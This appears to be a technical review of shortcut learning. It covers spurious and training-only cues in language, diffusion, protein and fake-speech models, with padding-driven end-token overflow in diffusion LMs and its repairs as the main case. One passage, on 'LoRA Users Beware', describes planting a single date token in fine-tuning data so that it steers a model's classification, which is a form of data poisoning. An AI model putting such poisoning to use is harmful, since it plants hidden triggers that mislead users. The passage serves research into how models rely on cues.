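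Fitting a new last layer is also a better test of whether a network has learned the content than blanking out the cue. Kirichenko and colleagues note that an all-black top half is not neutral, because a handwritten 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0. The network may treat the blank half as a 1 and keep relying on it, so it can score poorly even if it has learned the content.

### Tests in language models

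Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers and artificial data, but Kirichenko and colleagues also tested a text model. They fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained language model, to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. In the training data for this task, words like "never" often accompany contradictions. Accuracy on the worst group of examples was 65.9%. Training a new last layer, with the rest of the model unchanged, raised it to 74.7%, so the model had evidently encoded more of the meaning than it was using.

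More recent experiments plant the cue deliberately. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. In one experiment on film reviews, they inserted a single token, a date, at a random position in every training review of one class. They then added such a date to all 25,000 test reviews, and the model assigned 24,686 of them to the class that the date had marked in training. A model trained with the date in the other class instead assigned 24,488 to that class. A model trained without the dates split the reviews 14,003 to 10,997.

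The date was always present at inference in this experiment, so the result shows how strongly a perfect cue can override the content but doesn't show what happens when the cue is missing. Another experiment comes closer to that case, because only half of the reviews in one class had the extra token. As the rank increased, accuracy rose sharply on reviews with the token and stayed mostly flat on reviews without it. This fits the idea that examples without the token keep the content useful.

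Mateos Salles and colleagues also found that neither a larger model nor longer training removed the effect. When they added more dates, up to a tenth of the length of each marked review, a model with 24 billion parameters was still 12.3 percentage points more accurate on test data with the dates than on clean data. In a much smaller model trained at rank 1, the gap was 20.1 points after 500 training steps, 7.0 after 5,000 and 5.3 after 30,000. Even an ideal learner would use the dates and show some gap, because a date identified the class of every review that contained one. The early drop suggests that the small model was slow to learn the content, but the remaining gap is harder to interpret.

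The effect of rank depended on how conspicuous the cue was. A higher rank widened the gap when one token was added but narrowed it when many were, from 20.1 points at rank 1 to 7.0 at rank 64 in the small model after 500 steps. A thesis by Mateos Salles extends the study to models that also process images and reports the same reversal. The original paper tests only classification tasks and leaves open how such tokens affect models that generate text.

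Cues in text can also be less visible than an added date. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied links between a sentence's grammar and its topic. They fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on 21,606 synthetic examples that paired a subject with a fact about it, such as a place with its country. Each type of fact had its own sentence pattern, defined as a sequence of parts of speech. They kept the wording neutral so that the pattern, not the vocabulary, would mark the topic.

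The 7-billion-parameter model completed 92% of the facts correctly in their usual pattern but only 51% in a pattern from another topic. Replacing key words with their opposites reversed the meaning of the prompt, but accuracy was still 90% when the pattern stayed the same. The 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell further, from 94% to 40%, when the pattern came from another topic. Pretraining on 3 trillion tokens had probably taught the models many of these facts already. If so, fine-tuning made their access to those facts depend on the sentence pattern.

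Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same problem in models they had not fine-tuned, and the results were less uniform. When classifying tweets as positive or negative, OLMo-2's accuracy with reworded prompts fell from 85% to 48% when the sentence pattern came from another domain. Llama-4-Maverick, a larger open model, scored 33% in both cases. On a task about the logical relation between two sentences, Llama-4-Maverick's accuracy fell only from 84% to 81%. These tests are harder to interpret because the researchers did not know exactly which combinations of pattern and topic the models had seen in training.

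A sentence pattern is still there when people use the model, so it is an ordinary spurious correlation. The closest example of a cue that disappears comes from a technique meant to prevent learning. *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection* (2024) proposes RegText, which lets the owner of a text dataset add words that are strongly associated with each label but fairly rare in the data, such as "Nolan" in film reviews. A model trained on the altered text can predict the labels from these words, and RegText relies on this to limit what the model learns from the rest of the text.

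## Trailing padding in diffusion language models

End-token overflow gets worse as the canvas gets longer. Kim and colleagues asked LLaDA for a Python function that computes factorials. With a canvas of 128 tokens, it wrote a working function, but with 1,024 tokens it wrote "Sure," and filled the rest with end tokens. In their GSM8K tests with the larger canvas, answers averaged 1.2 tokens before the first end token, and 3.0% were correct. Dream, another open diffusion model of about the same size, solved none of the problems they drew from MATH, a set of competition problems.

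Padding misleads these models in two ways. Late positions mostly hold padding in training, so the model learns to expect end tokens there before it has written anything, which is why the decoder commits them so early. Some of the padding is also usually visible in training, so the model learns to infer the answer's length from it. This causes end tokens, once committed, to spread into the space that the answer needs.

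### The forecast for late positions

On a blank canvas, the question is the only text available to the model. Let $F(m)$ be the share of training answers with at most $m$ tokens. In a padded training answer, position $i$ holds an end token if the answer has at most $i-1$ tokens. A model whose predictions don't depend on the question should therefore give the end token a probability of $F(i-1)$ at that position. Liu and colleagues found this curve in the LLaDA model they fine-tuned. In the released LLaDA, Kim and colleagues found that the probability rose to almost 1 towards the end of a 1,024-token canvas before generation began.

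This prediction is sensible, because few answers run to 1,000 tokens. It causes trouble because the decoder commits the most confident predictions first. Padding is always the same symbol, while an unwritten answer could use many different words at any given position, so the decoder tends to commit the end tokens at the far end of the canvas first.

Liu and colleagues tested whether LLaDA could write a long answer without small blocks. On a canvas of 512 tokens, its GSM8K accuracy was 76.8% with blocks of 64 tokens but only 28.43% with a single block. When they banned the end token, single-block accuracy rose to 70.66%. Without a way to stop, the model often repeated its reasoning, so they graded the first answer it gave. The model evidently already had most of the ability to solve the problems, so this is the milder kind of harm, which a change at inference can undo.

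### The length in plain sight

The second route depends on how often the model sees padding in training. Suppose that 300 padded positions follow an answer. At masking rate $t$, all of them are hidden with probability $t^{300}$. LLaDA's training draws $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1, so the overall probability is

$$\int_0^1 t^{300}\,dt = \frac{1}{301}.$$

The number of visible padding tokens in a training draw is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300, so only one draw in 301 has none, whereas decoding always starts with none. Draws have about 150 on average, far more than it takes to locate the end of the answer. The factor $1/t$ in the loss doesn't compensate, because it gives each answer token the same expected weight at every masking rate. Draws without visible padding therefore also supply only 1/301 of the weight on the answer tokens.

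Those rare draws also mask nearly all of the answer. With a 100-token answer and 300 padded positions, their average masking rate is 301/302, which leaves about a third of one answer token visible on average. A half-written answer followed by only masked positions is therefore practically absent from training. Fewer than one draw in $10^{30}$ shows at least half of the answer and none of the padding.

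Block decoding puts the model in this position, because the later blocks stay masked until the decoder reaches them. Kim and colleagues object to block decoding partly because of this mismatch with training. Yet LLaDA does best with block decoding, so the absence of padding alone seems to do little damage. One reason may be that the mask token clearly marks what is missing, and the model has seen masks in every combination of positions. LLaDA might still do better if its training had included states like those in block decoding. Blockwise SFT, a fine-tuning method, hides the later blocks for this reason.

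False padding does more damage than missing padding because the model relies on its own guessed end tokens as heavily as it relied on the true ones in training. Kim and colleagues found that one end token sharply raises the probability of another end token even ten positions before it.

Liu and colleagues tested this on a single GSM8K problem that LLaDA had failed because of overflow. They let the decoder commit end tokens as before but stopped all other positions from attending to them. The first end tokens still appeared at the far end of the canvas, but they no longer spread, and the model reached the correct answer. Liu and colleagues conclude that the spreading is the main cause of overflow. One example is weak evidence for that claim, although it is consistent with the conditional probabilities that Kim and colleagues measured.

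### How end tokens spread

Liu and colleagues prove two theorems about an idealised model whose forecasts follow $F$ exactly. The first concerns a blank canvas. Let $r$ be the first position where an end token is more likely than everything else combined:

$$r = \min\{i : F(i-1) > \tfrac12\}.$$

If the decoder's first block reaches position $r$, the decoder places an end token at every position it selects from $r$ onwards in that block. The end token has a probability above one half at these positions, so no other token can be more likely.

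The second theorem starts after end tokens have filled every position from $r$ to the end of the canvas. The model treats them as real padding, which would mean that the answer has at most $r-1$ tokens. For an earlier position $i$, the probability of an end token rises from $F(i-1)$ to

$$\frac{F(i-1)}{F(r-1)}.$$

If this exceeds one half, position $i$ also receives an end token when the decoder selects it.

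Suppose the training answers are equally likely to have any length from 1 to 400 tokens, so $F(m) = m/400$. An end token is more likely than not at position $i$ when $i-1 > 200$, so the first such position is $r = 202$. Once end tokens fill the canvas from there on, the condition becomes $2(i-1) > 201$, and the first position that meets it is 102. Once they fill the canvas from position 102 on, the condition becomes $2(i-1) > 101$, and the first position is 52.

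| End tokens start at position | Share of training answers that fit in front of them |
|---|---|
| 202 | 50% |
| 102 | 25% |
| 52 | 13% |

Further rounds carry the end tokens to position 3, which leaves room for two tokens of text.

The theorems determine which token a selected position receives, but not which position the decoder selects. In this example, predictions next to the end tokens have very high confidence. With end tokens from position 202 onwards, position 201 gets an end token with probability 200/201, or 99.5%. Position 200 then gets one with probability 199/200, and each new end token down to position 52 has a probability of at least 98%. But the chance that all 150 are correct is only 51/201, or about 25%. A decoder that accepts any prediction with a confidence of at least 90% would continue adding end tokens down to position 10.

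Words that the model fills in early can stop end tokens from spreading, since an answer can't end before its last word. Overflow therefore depends on whether words or end tokens fill the positions first, and padding lets the end tokens start much earlier. The calculation ignores anything the model can infer about length from the question. A model that correctly expected a long answer would start placing end tokens later.

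### Changing the padding

Rainbow Padding, which Kim and colleagues proposed in October 2025, removes the head start by making padding harder to predict. Each training answer has one end token, followed by seven different padding tokens in a repeating cycle. Before any tokens are decoded, the model can't predict which of the seven belongs at a given late position, because that depends on where the answer ends. If every starting point is equally likely, each padding token gets a probability of about 1/7, or 14%. In the trained model, no padding token exceeded 20% at the first decoding step, so the decoder mostly filled in words before padding.

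They fine-tuned the base version of LLaDA on the same half a million examples with each kind of padding. On a 1,024-token canvas decoded as one block, accuracy on MATH was 0.9% with end-token padding and 34.3% with Rainbow Padding. The average answer was 1.4 tokens long with end-token padding and 286 with Rainbow Padding. These scores come from random subsets of somewhat over 100 problems, but the differences are much larger than the sampling error. Rainbow Padding also helps a model that has already learned to end its answers too early. One pass of light fine-tuning, which took about six hours on two GPUs, raised the released LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K from 3.0% to 72.7%.

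The cycle of padding tokens has to be regular and long enough. When Kim and colleagues drew the padding tokens at random, the model failed to learn where padding belongs. With a single padding token, separate from the end token, accuracy was 21.9% on MATH and 15.9% on GSM8K. GSM8K accuracy rose to 58.3% with three padding tokens and 79.6% with seven. A single padding token recreates the original problem because all the probability at late positions again falls on one symbol.

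VoidPadding (Liu et al., June 2026) nevertheless performs well with a single filler token. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the released LLaDA and decoded GSM8K answers in a single block of 512 tokens. VoidPadding reached 78.6%, compared with 66.6% for their own run of Rainbow Padding on the same data. The two groups seem to disagree about whether one padding token is enough.

The two groups' results agree once we account for the decoder. VoidPadding bans the filler at inference, while Kim and colleagues did not ban theirs. When Liu and colleagues lifted the ban, their accuracy fell from 78.6% to 14.4%, close to the 15.9% that Kim and colleagues report. The table shows GSM8K accuracy after each group fine-tuned the base version of LLaDA. The results for the 1,024-token canvas are from Kim and colleagues, and those for the 512-token canvas are from Liu and colleagues. Both groups decoded the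 canvas as one block.

| Padding after the first end token | Can the decoder place it? | Canvas of 1,024 | Canvas of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More end tokens | Yes | 40.2% | 11.8% |
| One padding token | Yes | 15.9% | 43.1% |
| Seven padding tokens in a cycle | Yes | 79.6% | 75.5% |
| One padding token | No | not tested | 75.3% |

The groups differ on whether one unrestricted padding token is better or worse than extra end tokens. In both experiments, the single padding token does far worse than the cycle, and in the second, the ban closes almost the whole gap.

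In the uniform example, banning the filler doesn't move the problem to the end token, even though the decoder may still place it. With 400 equally likely lengths, the true end token falls on any given position in only one answer out of 400. Banning the filler and rescaling the remaining probabilities raises the end token's probability at position 202 to only 1/200. The end token becomes likely only near position 401, where it leaves room for even the longest answer.

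The ban needs a second rule. A standard decoder keeps going until the canvas is full, and without filler it has to put something else after the end of the answer. VoidPadding therefore stops as soon as it has filled every position before the first end token. Without this rule, GSM8K accuracy in the single block fell from 78.6% to 65.7% for the model tuned from the released LLaDA, and from 75.3% to 2.9% for the one tuned from the base version. Stopping early also reduced the average number of passes Dream needed per GSM8K answer from 512 to 157.

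VoidPadding outperforms Rainbow Padding on average, but not on every benchmark. With the released LLaDA as the starting point and a single block of 512 tokens, VoidPadding averaged 48.2% across four maths and programming benchmarks, compared with 43.2% for Rainbow Padding and 31.8% for the original model. On the 500 MATH problems, both methods scored just under 28%. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, the original model scored 44.5%, higher than either method.

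Both repairs leave the training-only cue in place. The filler or the coloured cycle is still visible in most training draws, and the model can still infer the answer's length from it. Both methods work by keeping false padding off the canvas while the decoder writes the answer. VoidPadding goes slightly further by always masking the end token during training, so the model has to predict that token and cannot use it to infer the answer's length.

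### Changing the decoder

In a November 2026 analysis, Makarov and colleagues changed only the order in which tokens are committed, not the models themselves, and compared three rules on GSM8K. The standard decoder can commit a token anywhere in the current block. The second rule is the same, except that it allows an end token only at the leftmost masked position. The third applies that restriction to all tokens, so each step commits an unbroken run of confident tokens starting from the left. They tested two sizes of Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion, LLaDA with two different prompts, and Fast-dLLM v2, which its developers adapted from a left-to-right model.

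| Model and block size | Standard | End token only at the left | All tokens only from the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3B, 256 | 54.5% | 87.2% | 88.1% |
| Nemotron 8B, 256 | 73.8% | 90.4% | 88.8% |
| LLaDA, first prompt, 256 | 50.6% | 54.0% | 71.6% |
| LLaDA, second prompt, 256 | 35.5% | 57.4% | 82.3% |
| Fast-dLLM v2, 128 | 79.4% | 79.5% | 85.4% |

Padding is not always the cause when a diffusion language model loses accuracy in large blocks. Misplaced end tokens account for essentially all of the loss in the Nemotron models but almost none of it in Fast-dLLM v2, which loses accuracy because its decoder commits ordinary words before the text to their left exists. LLaDA has both problems, in proportions that depend on the prompt. In another group's evaluation software, restricting the end token raised LLaDA's accuracy from 13.2% to 64.5%, and committing the leftmost position at every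 step raised it to 79.3%.

Most of the harmful end tokens came from the decoder's fallback, which commits a single token when no prediction passes the 90% confidence threshold. In a large block, that token is often an end token far to the right. In the Nemotron models, these fallback end tokens typically had a confidence of only 64% to 70% and sat 22 to 31 positions ahead of the text. With blocks of 256, the smaller model solved 26% of the affected GSM8K problems, compared with 89% of the same problems when end tokens could appear only at the left. Of the 139 answers with an end token one to four positions ahead, 1% were correct.

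Stopping early does little harm when the answer is short anyway. With a block of 256 tokens, every news summary LLaDA wrote under the standard rule stopped almost immediately, and the summaries scored 2.4 for overlap with reference summaries, compared with 24.6 when LLaDA worked from the left. Its single-sentence translations barely changed, since the reference translations had a median length of 17 words.

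Makarov and colleagues suspect that padding is why the models so readily predict end tokens at late positions, but they trained no models and so could not test this. Nemotron was trained with blocks of 32, and these tests used much larger ones, so its predictions that far ahead may be poor for reasons other than padding. In blocks of up to 64, the end tokens it committed early usually marked the right length.

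The padding and decoder explanations are compatible. Changing the padding but not the decoder raised the base LLaDA from 0.9% to 34.3% on MATH, and changing the decoder but not the weights raised the released LLaDA from 13.2% to 79.3% on GSM8K. Overflow requires both a model that strongly predicts end tokens at late positions and a decoder that fills in those tokens before the answer, and removing either prevents most of it.

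The choice between the two repairs depends on how useful it is to fill in tokens in any order. Kim and colleagues want to keep this ability, which they consider a core strength of diffusion models and important for planning. In tests by Makarov and colleagues, it added little speed. A decoder that worked only from the left committed at least 92% as many tokens per pass as the standard decoder in all 34 settings they compared, because the model's confidence in most tokens became high only when the finished text had nearly reached them. But their tasks all suit writing from left to right, and they did not test puzzles such as Sudoku, where earlier work found that other orders help.

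### Models that train on their own answers

Diffusion models can also drift towards early endings when developers train them on their own output, a common way to make them faster. In *Sampler Drift and Learning Error in Self-Distilled Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Han (2026) followed LLaDA and Dream through four rounds of this training. In each round, the current model answered 2,000 GSM8K questions on a 256-token canvas, and the next model trained on those answers. The decoder worked in blocks of 32 and filled four randomly chosen positions per step. The average position of the first end token moved from 199 to 47 for LLaDA and from 170 to 53 for Dream. By the fourth round, every answer had text after its first end token.

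This drift comes partly from drawing several tokens at once. The model draws each token without regard to the others, so an end token can appear before words produced in the same step. The original LLaDA's first end token came at position 233 on average when it filled one position per step, and at position 80 when it filled 32.

Han proves a limit on this effect. Suppose a stretch of text contains no end token with probability $p$ when the model fills one position at a time. With up to $n$ positions per step, that probability is at least $p^n$, provided that the model's end-token predictions don't depend on the words. For example, a stretch that has no end tokens 90% of the time with one position per step would have none at least about 66% of the time with four. The original LLaDA fell below this minimum in five of ten planned tests, probably because its end-token predictions do depend on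 the words. Text written in parallel made the model expect more end tokens than text written one token at a time.

Parallel decoding explained only about half of the first round's drift. When Han had the newly trained LLaDA fill one position at a time, its answers still ended about 52 tokens earlier than the ones it had trained on. Parallel decoding shortened them by another 48 tokens. Some of the drift therefore came from the training itself, and padding was an obvious possible cause.

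Han tested this by repeating the first round of training with and without the padding, using two sets of random draws. Han measured how far the model's predicted number of end tokens exceeded the actual number in texts where no end token was visible. Removing the padding lowered this excess by 0.382 with one set of draws and raised it by 0.082 with the other. Changing only the random draws shifted the excess by 0.15 to 0.35, so the experiment could not have detected a moderate effect in either direction.

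The appendix therefore draws no conclusion, but the main text calls padding "at most a minor contributor" because the models trained without it also ended too early. That result shows only that the drift can occur without padding in the new training round, not how much padding contributes. The test also provides little evidence about the origin of overflow, because LLaDA had already learned from end-token padding before the experiment began, and one round without padding would not necessarily undo that learning.

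The drift was much weaker under the rule developers normally use, which keeps the most confident tokens. LLaDA's first end token moved only from position 236 to 224 over four rounds, although the model's accuracy fell from 61% to 50%.

### Putting the forecast to use

The expectation that causes overflow also carries information about how much room an answer needs. *ρ-EOS* (Yang, Jiang and Shao, 2026) uses it to adjust the canvas while the model is writing. At each step, the program calculates the share of the remaining blanks for which an end token is the model's first choice. It adds blanks at the end when a low share suggests that the answer needs more room, and removes some when a high share suggests that there is room to spare.

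DAEDAL, an earlier method that Yang and colleagues compare with theirs, can only lengthen the canvas. It starts with a short canvas and adds blanks until the model is confident that the last positions hold end tokens. During generation, it inserts more blanks where the model's confidence is low. Neither method requires training.

ρ-EOS and DAEDAL both work well under favourable conditions. With LLaDA on GSM8K, ρ-EOS scored 84.2% and DAEDAL 84.6% when starting from 64 blanks, while a fixed canvas of 64 scored 47.9%. The best fixed canvas had 1,024 positions and scored 83.9%, but the evaluation took ten times as long as with ρ-EOS. A fixed canvas of 2,048 still scored at least 82.7%, so overflow was not a problem in these tests, presumably because the decoder worked in small blocks.

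The results also offer some evidence on whether the model can predict the length of a particular answer or has learned only how long answers tend to be. With ρ-EOS, the average canvas grew to 361 tokens on GSM8K and 682 on 500 harder problems from MATH, so the signal evidently distinguishes between kinds of problem. But ρ-EOS keeps measuring the signal while the model generates the answer, so some of the difference may come from the text already written rather than from the question.

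Overflow can still affect methods that read the forecast from end tokens, because the decoder can still commit those tokens. Liu and colleagues compared two such methods, DAEDAL and ρ-EOS, with their own, which reads the forecast from the banned filler before generation starts. With a starting canvas of 64 and blocks of 32, average scores over four benchmarks were 50.8% for DAEDAL, 45.5% for ρ-EOS and 51.3% for the filler method. With both set to 256, DAEDAL fell to 23.5% and ρ-EOS to 40.9%, while the filler method scored 50.0%.

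A more radical option is to train without a canvas of blanks to fill. In *Beyond Masks*, Ding, Ding and colleagues (2026) train a diffusion model that starts from an empty sequence and inserts tokens until the text is complete, so there is no padding to learn from.

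## Length, padding and silence in other sequence models

In left-to-right language models, causal attention prevents answer tokens from attending to the padding after them, so padding doesn't cause end-token overflow. It can cause the opposite failure, in which the model doesn't learn to stop. Length can also become a shortcut in models that don't generate anything, such as text classifiers and fake-speech detectors.

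### Losing the end token

Training software for left-to-right models often removes padding from the loss by looking at the tokens themselves. Wherever it finds the padding token, it replaces the label with −100. This works if padding has its own token, but some models come without one, and developers then often pad with the end token. The software can't distinguish the end token that closes the answer from the copies after it, so it removes them all from the loss. For the answer "It is Paris", the labels are as follows:

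| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate padding token | It | is | Paris | end | −100 | −100 |
| End token used as padding | It | is | Paris | −100 | −100 | −100 |

In the second case, the model isn't trained on what comes after "Paris". The answer "By flapping their two wings" has the same problem even though it fills its row without padding, because the software checks which token it finds but ignores the token's position.

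The remaining labels push the model slightly further away from stopping. A language model gives every candidate token a score $z$ and converts the scores into probabilities. At a position where the correct token is a word, the gradient of the loss with respect to the end token's score is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_{\text{end}}} = p_{\text{end}},$$

where $p_{\text{end}}$ is the probability of the end token. This is always positive, so gradient descent lowers the score. At the position where the answer really ends, the gradient is $p_{\text{end}} - 1$, which raises the score, but the loss mask has removed that position. The model may still stop if its earlier training taught it to. Otherwise it keeps writing until it reaches the program's length limit.

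Dukić, Glavaš and Šnajder (2025), in *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling*, avoided this problem when they fine-tuned five open models to label parts of sentences, such as names. They padded with a reserved token or the token for unknown words, and kept the loss on the single end token after each answer. They didn't train a faulty version for comparison, but a model isn't trained to predict the end token if its label is masked. Another solution is to build the loss mask from the length of each answer, so the first end token keeps its label whichever token is used for padding.

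A left-to-right model could also count every copy of the end token in the loss, as LLaDA does, without much harm, because it stops generating at the first end token.

### Padding in front of the prompt

Programs often run several prompts through a model at once, and these also need padding to equal length. A left-to-right model continues from the last position in each row, so padding on the right would come between a short prompt and its answer. Programs therefore pad on the left. Every token of the prompt and answer then comes after the padding, so the attention mask has to hide the padding because causal attention no longer does.

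In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) tested how chat models respond when padding is not masked correctly, for example because a programmer forgot to supply a mask. They placed up to 128 padding tokens before each of 128 questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and marked the padding as real input. They compared ten models' answers with reference answers, using one measure of shared wording and one of similar meaning.

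With four or more padding tokens, quality fell sharply in both sizes of Llama 2 and in a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters. Two other Qwen models also lost a lot of quality. The Gemma models kept high scores throughout. When the prompt was "Are you a human?", the smaller Llama 2 gave a sensible answer after four padding tokens, an empty one after eight, and a jumble of digits and word fragments after 16.

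The ten models date from 2023 and 2024, and the older and smaller ones did worst, so newer models may do better. This failure is the reverse of losing a training-only cue. Training normally masks padding, so a model gets little or no training on padding as real input, but a faulty program can supply it that way later.

State-space models, an alternative to transformers, have no attention for a mask to act on. They process text from left to right and compress everything so far into a state of fixed size. In simplified form, the state after position $t$ is

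$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the input at that position, $A_t$ controls how much of the old state remains, and $B_t$ controls how the new input enters. A padding token changes the state like any other token, and all later predictions depend on that state.

In *Falcon Mamba*, Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues (2024) pad a 7-billion-parameter model's inputs on the left and set the values at padded positions to zero, both before and after a short convolution that mixes neighbouring positions. They avoid padding on the right because it can make predictions inaccurate at inference, although it works during training, when the loss mask excludes it. If the state starts at zero and $u_t$ is zero throughout the padding, the state is still zero when the first real token arrives, as it would be without padding. Zeroing only before the convolution might not be enough, because a convolution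 that adds a constant can turn zeros into nonzero values. Zuo and colleagues don't report how much this improves accuracy.

### Proteins of the wrong length

Proteins are chains of amino acids, which a model can treat much like tokens in text. *Diffusion on language model encodings for protein sequence generation* (Meshchaninov, Strashnov and colleagues, 2025) describes a protein generator called DiMA. It starts from random vectors rather than mask tokens and refines all positions together over many steps. Like LLaDA, it needs a way to set the length of its output.

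The DiMA paper compares versions of its protein-generating model trained with and without padding masks. With the masks, the model couldn't attend to padding, and padding didn't count in the loss. At inference, the program picked a length at random from those of the training proteins and gave the model exactly that many positions. Without the masks, all positions counted in the loss, and the model had to determine the length itself during generation. The lengths of its proteins then drifted away from those in the training data. The paper shows this drift in a plot but doesn't quantify it.

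Another experiment, on a different dataset, measured quality with pLDDT, a 0-to-100 score for how confidently a program predicts a protein's structure. The full version of DiMA scored 83.3, close to the 80.7 of real proteins. A version that learned to generate padding and didn't receive a length scored 65.0, while random sequences scored 24.8. The proteins from the padding version were more varied and less similar to the training data than those from the full version, but the same is true of random sequences. Because the two versions differed in both their training and the source of the length, the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes.

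DiMA's masked version splits the task in the same way as the earlier formula for answers and their lengths. The program supplies the length, and the model generates a protein to fit it. The model has a length in both training and inference, so length is not a training-only cue. This suits DiMA because it was generating proteins without any particular request, so any realistic length would do. A chatbot can't simply draw a length from its training answers, because the right length depends on the question.

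### Length as a label cue

Even in text classification, a model can sometimes predict the label from the text's length. Baillargeon and Lamontagne (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks*, encountered this while working on early warnings of very costly insurance claims, whose files differ in length from those of ordinary claims. If such a model trains on completed files but has to assess new claims, the final length is a cue that exists only in training, because new files have not yet reached it.

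They recreated the problem with public datasets by deleting training examples until length alone separated the classes. For Yelp, for instance, they kept only negative reviews longer than 127 tokens and positive reviews of 127 tokens or fewer. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, and tested it on the full test set, on the part that followed the same length pattern, and on the part that reversed it. The table gives the accuracy from single runs.

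| Task | Training data | Full test set | Same pattern | Reversed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | Original | 94.7% | 95.1% | 94.1% |
| Amazon reviews | Separated by length | 53.4% | 100% | 0% |
| Yelp reviews | Original | 97.6% | 98.0% | 97.1% |
| Yelp reviews | Separated by length | 56.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Logical relation between sentences | Original | 82.9% | 82.1% | 83.3% |
| Logical relation between sentences | Separated by length | 34.1% | 100% | 13.3% |
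| Whether a passage answers a question | Original | 91.4% | 91.3% | 91.6% |
| Whether a passage answers a question | Separated by length | 46.3% | 100% | 0% |

In the training sets separated by length, length was always right, so even an ideal learner would have used it.

Baillargeon and Lamontagne also let the lengths of the two classes overlap. Accuracy on reversed Yelp reviews was 89% with 80% overlap, 43% with 50% overlap, and 19% with 25% overlap. An ideal learner would have had trouble too. With 50% overlap, every training review shorter than 90 tokens was positive and every one longer than 230 was negative, so the model needed the content only for reviews between those lengths.

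Another test suggests that the pretrained model still had useful information about the content. RoBERTa got 51% of the reversed examples right when only its final classification layers were trained on data separated by length, but none right when only its encoder, the large middle part of the network, was trained. Kirichenko and colleagues similarly found that an image classifier's features could still represent content that its predictions didn't reflect.

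Deleting the training reviews outside the length range where the classes overlapped raised accuracy on the full test set from 60.0% to 94.7% for Amazon reviews with a 25% overlap, the same as with the original training data. This method can't work if the classes don't overlap, because no reviews would remain. Baillargeon and Lamontagne also used RoBERTa to lengthen short reviews and shorten long ones. This raised accuracy from 60.0% to only 69.2% in the same Amazon case, and lowered it from 94.4% to 86.6% for Yelp reviews with an 80% overlap.

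Language models can also pick up this shortcut from a prompt. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, prompted five models of 2.7 to 8 billion parameters with 16 solved examples, the eight shortest from one class and the eight longest from the other. In a dataset of sentence pairs labeled as paraphrases or not, the examples averaged about 28 words in one class and 84 in the other, including the wording of the prompt. They sorted the test inputs into six groups by length and found that the models did worse on inputs whose length didn't match the examples of their class.

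The bias usually appeared with about eight examples and tended to grow with more. On one dataset, a difference of only two or three words between the classes' average lengths was enough to produce the bias. Model size had no consistent effect in tests of four sizes from one model family, ranging from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters.

A model's weights don't change when it learns from examples in a prompt, so gradient starvation can't directly explain this bias. The examples fit a rule about length just as well as the intended rule, and the model has little other evidence about which rule is intended. Schoch and Ji also fine-tuned models on 200 examples in which length correlated with class, then counteracted the resulting bias by adding 16 randomly chosen examples to the prompt. Examples with the opposite length pattern worked less well, because the models picked up the opposite bias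 instead.

### Silence in fake-speech detection

ASVspoof 2019 is a widely used dataset for training and testing detectors of fake speech. One part contains recordings of real people and clips from systems that turn text into speech or change one voice into another. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) found in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* that the real recordings tended to have much longer silences at the start and end than the fake clips. Developers usually design text-to-speech systems to produce no silence there, and often trim it from the training speech.

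Researchers compare such detectors by their equal error rate. A detector gives each clip a score, and clips above some threshold count as fake. With a higher threshold, the detector flags fewer real clips but lets more fakes through. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of real clips flagged as fake equals the share of fakes accepted as real. At an equal error rate of 15%, the detector is wrong about 15 of every 100 real clips and 15 of every 100 fakes. A score unrelated to the label gives an equal error rate of 50%.

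Müller and colleagues trained a small neural network using only the length of each clip's opening silence, in seconds. Its equal error rate on the evaluation set was 15.12%. They then tested how much full detectors depended on silence. A detector based on an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, had an error rate of 7.35% on the original clips, which rose to 35.32% when they trimmed the silence from the evaluation clips only.

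Part of that increase comes from losing useful information, which would affect any detector. When the same kind of detector was also trained on trimmed clips, its error rate was 27.28%. Reliance on silence therefore seems to account for about 8 points of the increase, and the loss of information for the other 20. The error rates of two other designs rose similarly, from 5.87% and 7.48% with silence to 27.23% and 26.27% when trained without it. For RawNet2, an official baseline of the 2021 ASVspoof challenge, training on trimmed clips raised the rate from 3.61% to 15.50%.

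Silence can be a legitimate cue, because a real recording of it contains faint background noise and traces of the microphone that a speech generator may fail to imitate. Müller and colleagues accept detecting fakes this way and object only to the difference in duration. Trimming the silence removes both cues, so the trimming tests can't show how much of a detector's accuracy came from duration alone. The result from the network that received only the duration shows how well that cue by itself separates real speech from fake.

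Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, measured the cue again and checked whether it carried over to other recordings. They trained a logistic regression on only the lengths of the opening and closing silences, both in the whole clip and in its central four seconds. They counted sound as silence if it was a set number of decibels quieter than the clip's loudest moment. The classifier's equal error rate on the ASVspoof evaluation set was 18.82% with a threshold of 30 decibels and 23.40% with a threshold of 40.

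The same classifiers had error rates of 49.20% and 58.39% on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake recordings of public figures. The second rate is worse than chance because fake clips in this collection tend to have longer opening silences than real ones, the reverse of ASVspoof. At the 40-decibel threshold, the median opening silence in ASVspoof was 0.77 seconds for real clips and 0.05 seconds for fakes. The In-the-Wild medians were zero for real clips and 0.24 seconds for fakes.

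Elabid and Arar then studied WavLM Base, a pretrained speech model with 12 transformer layers. They left the model unchanged and trained a small classifier on each layer's output, with and without the silences at the ends of the clips. The table gives the equal error rates for one of their classifiers on layer 4.

| Training clips | ASVspoof, original | ASVspoof, trimmed | In-the-Wild, original | In-the-Wild, trimmed |
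|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.48% | 7.75% | 18.26% | 17.63% |
| Trimmed | 5.37% | 5.99% | 16.93% | 15.08% |

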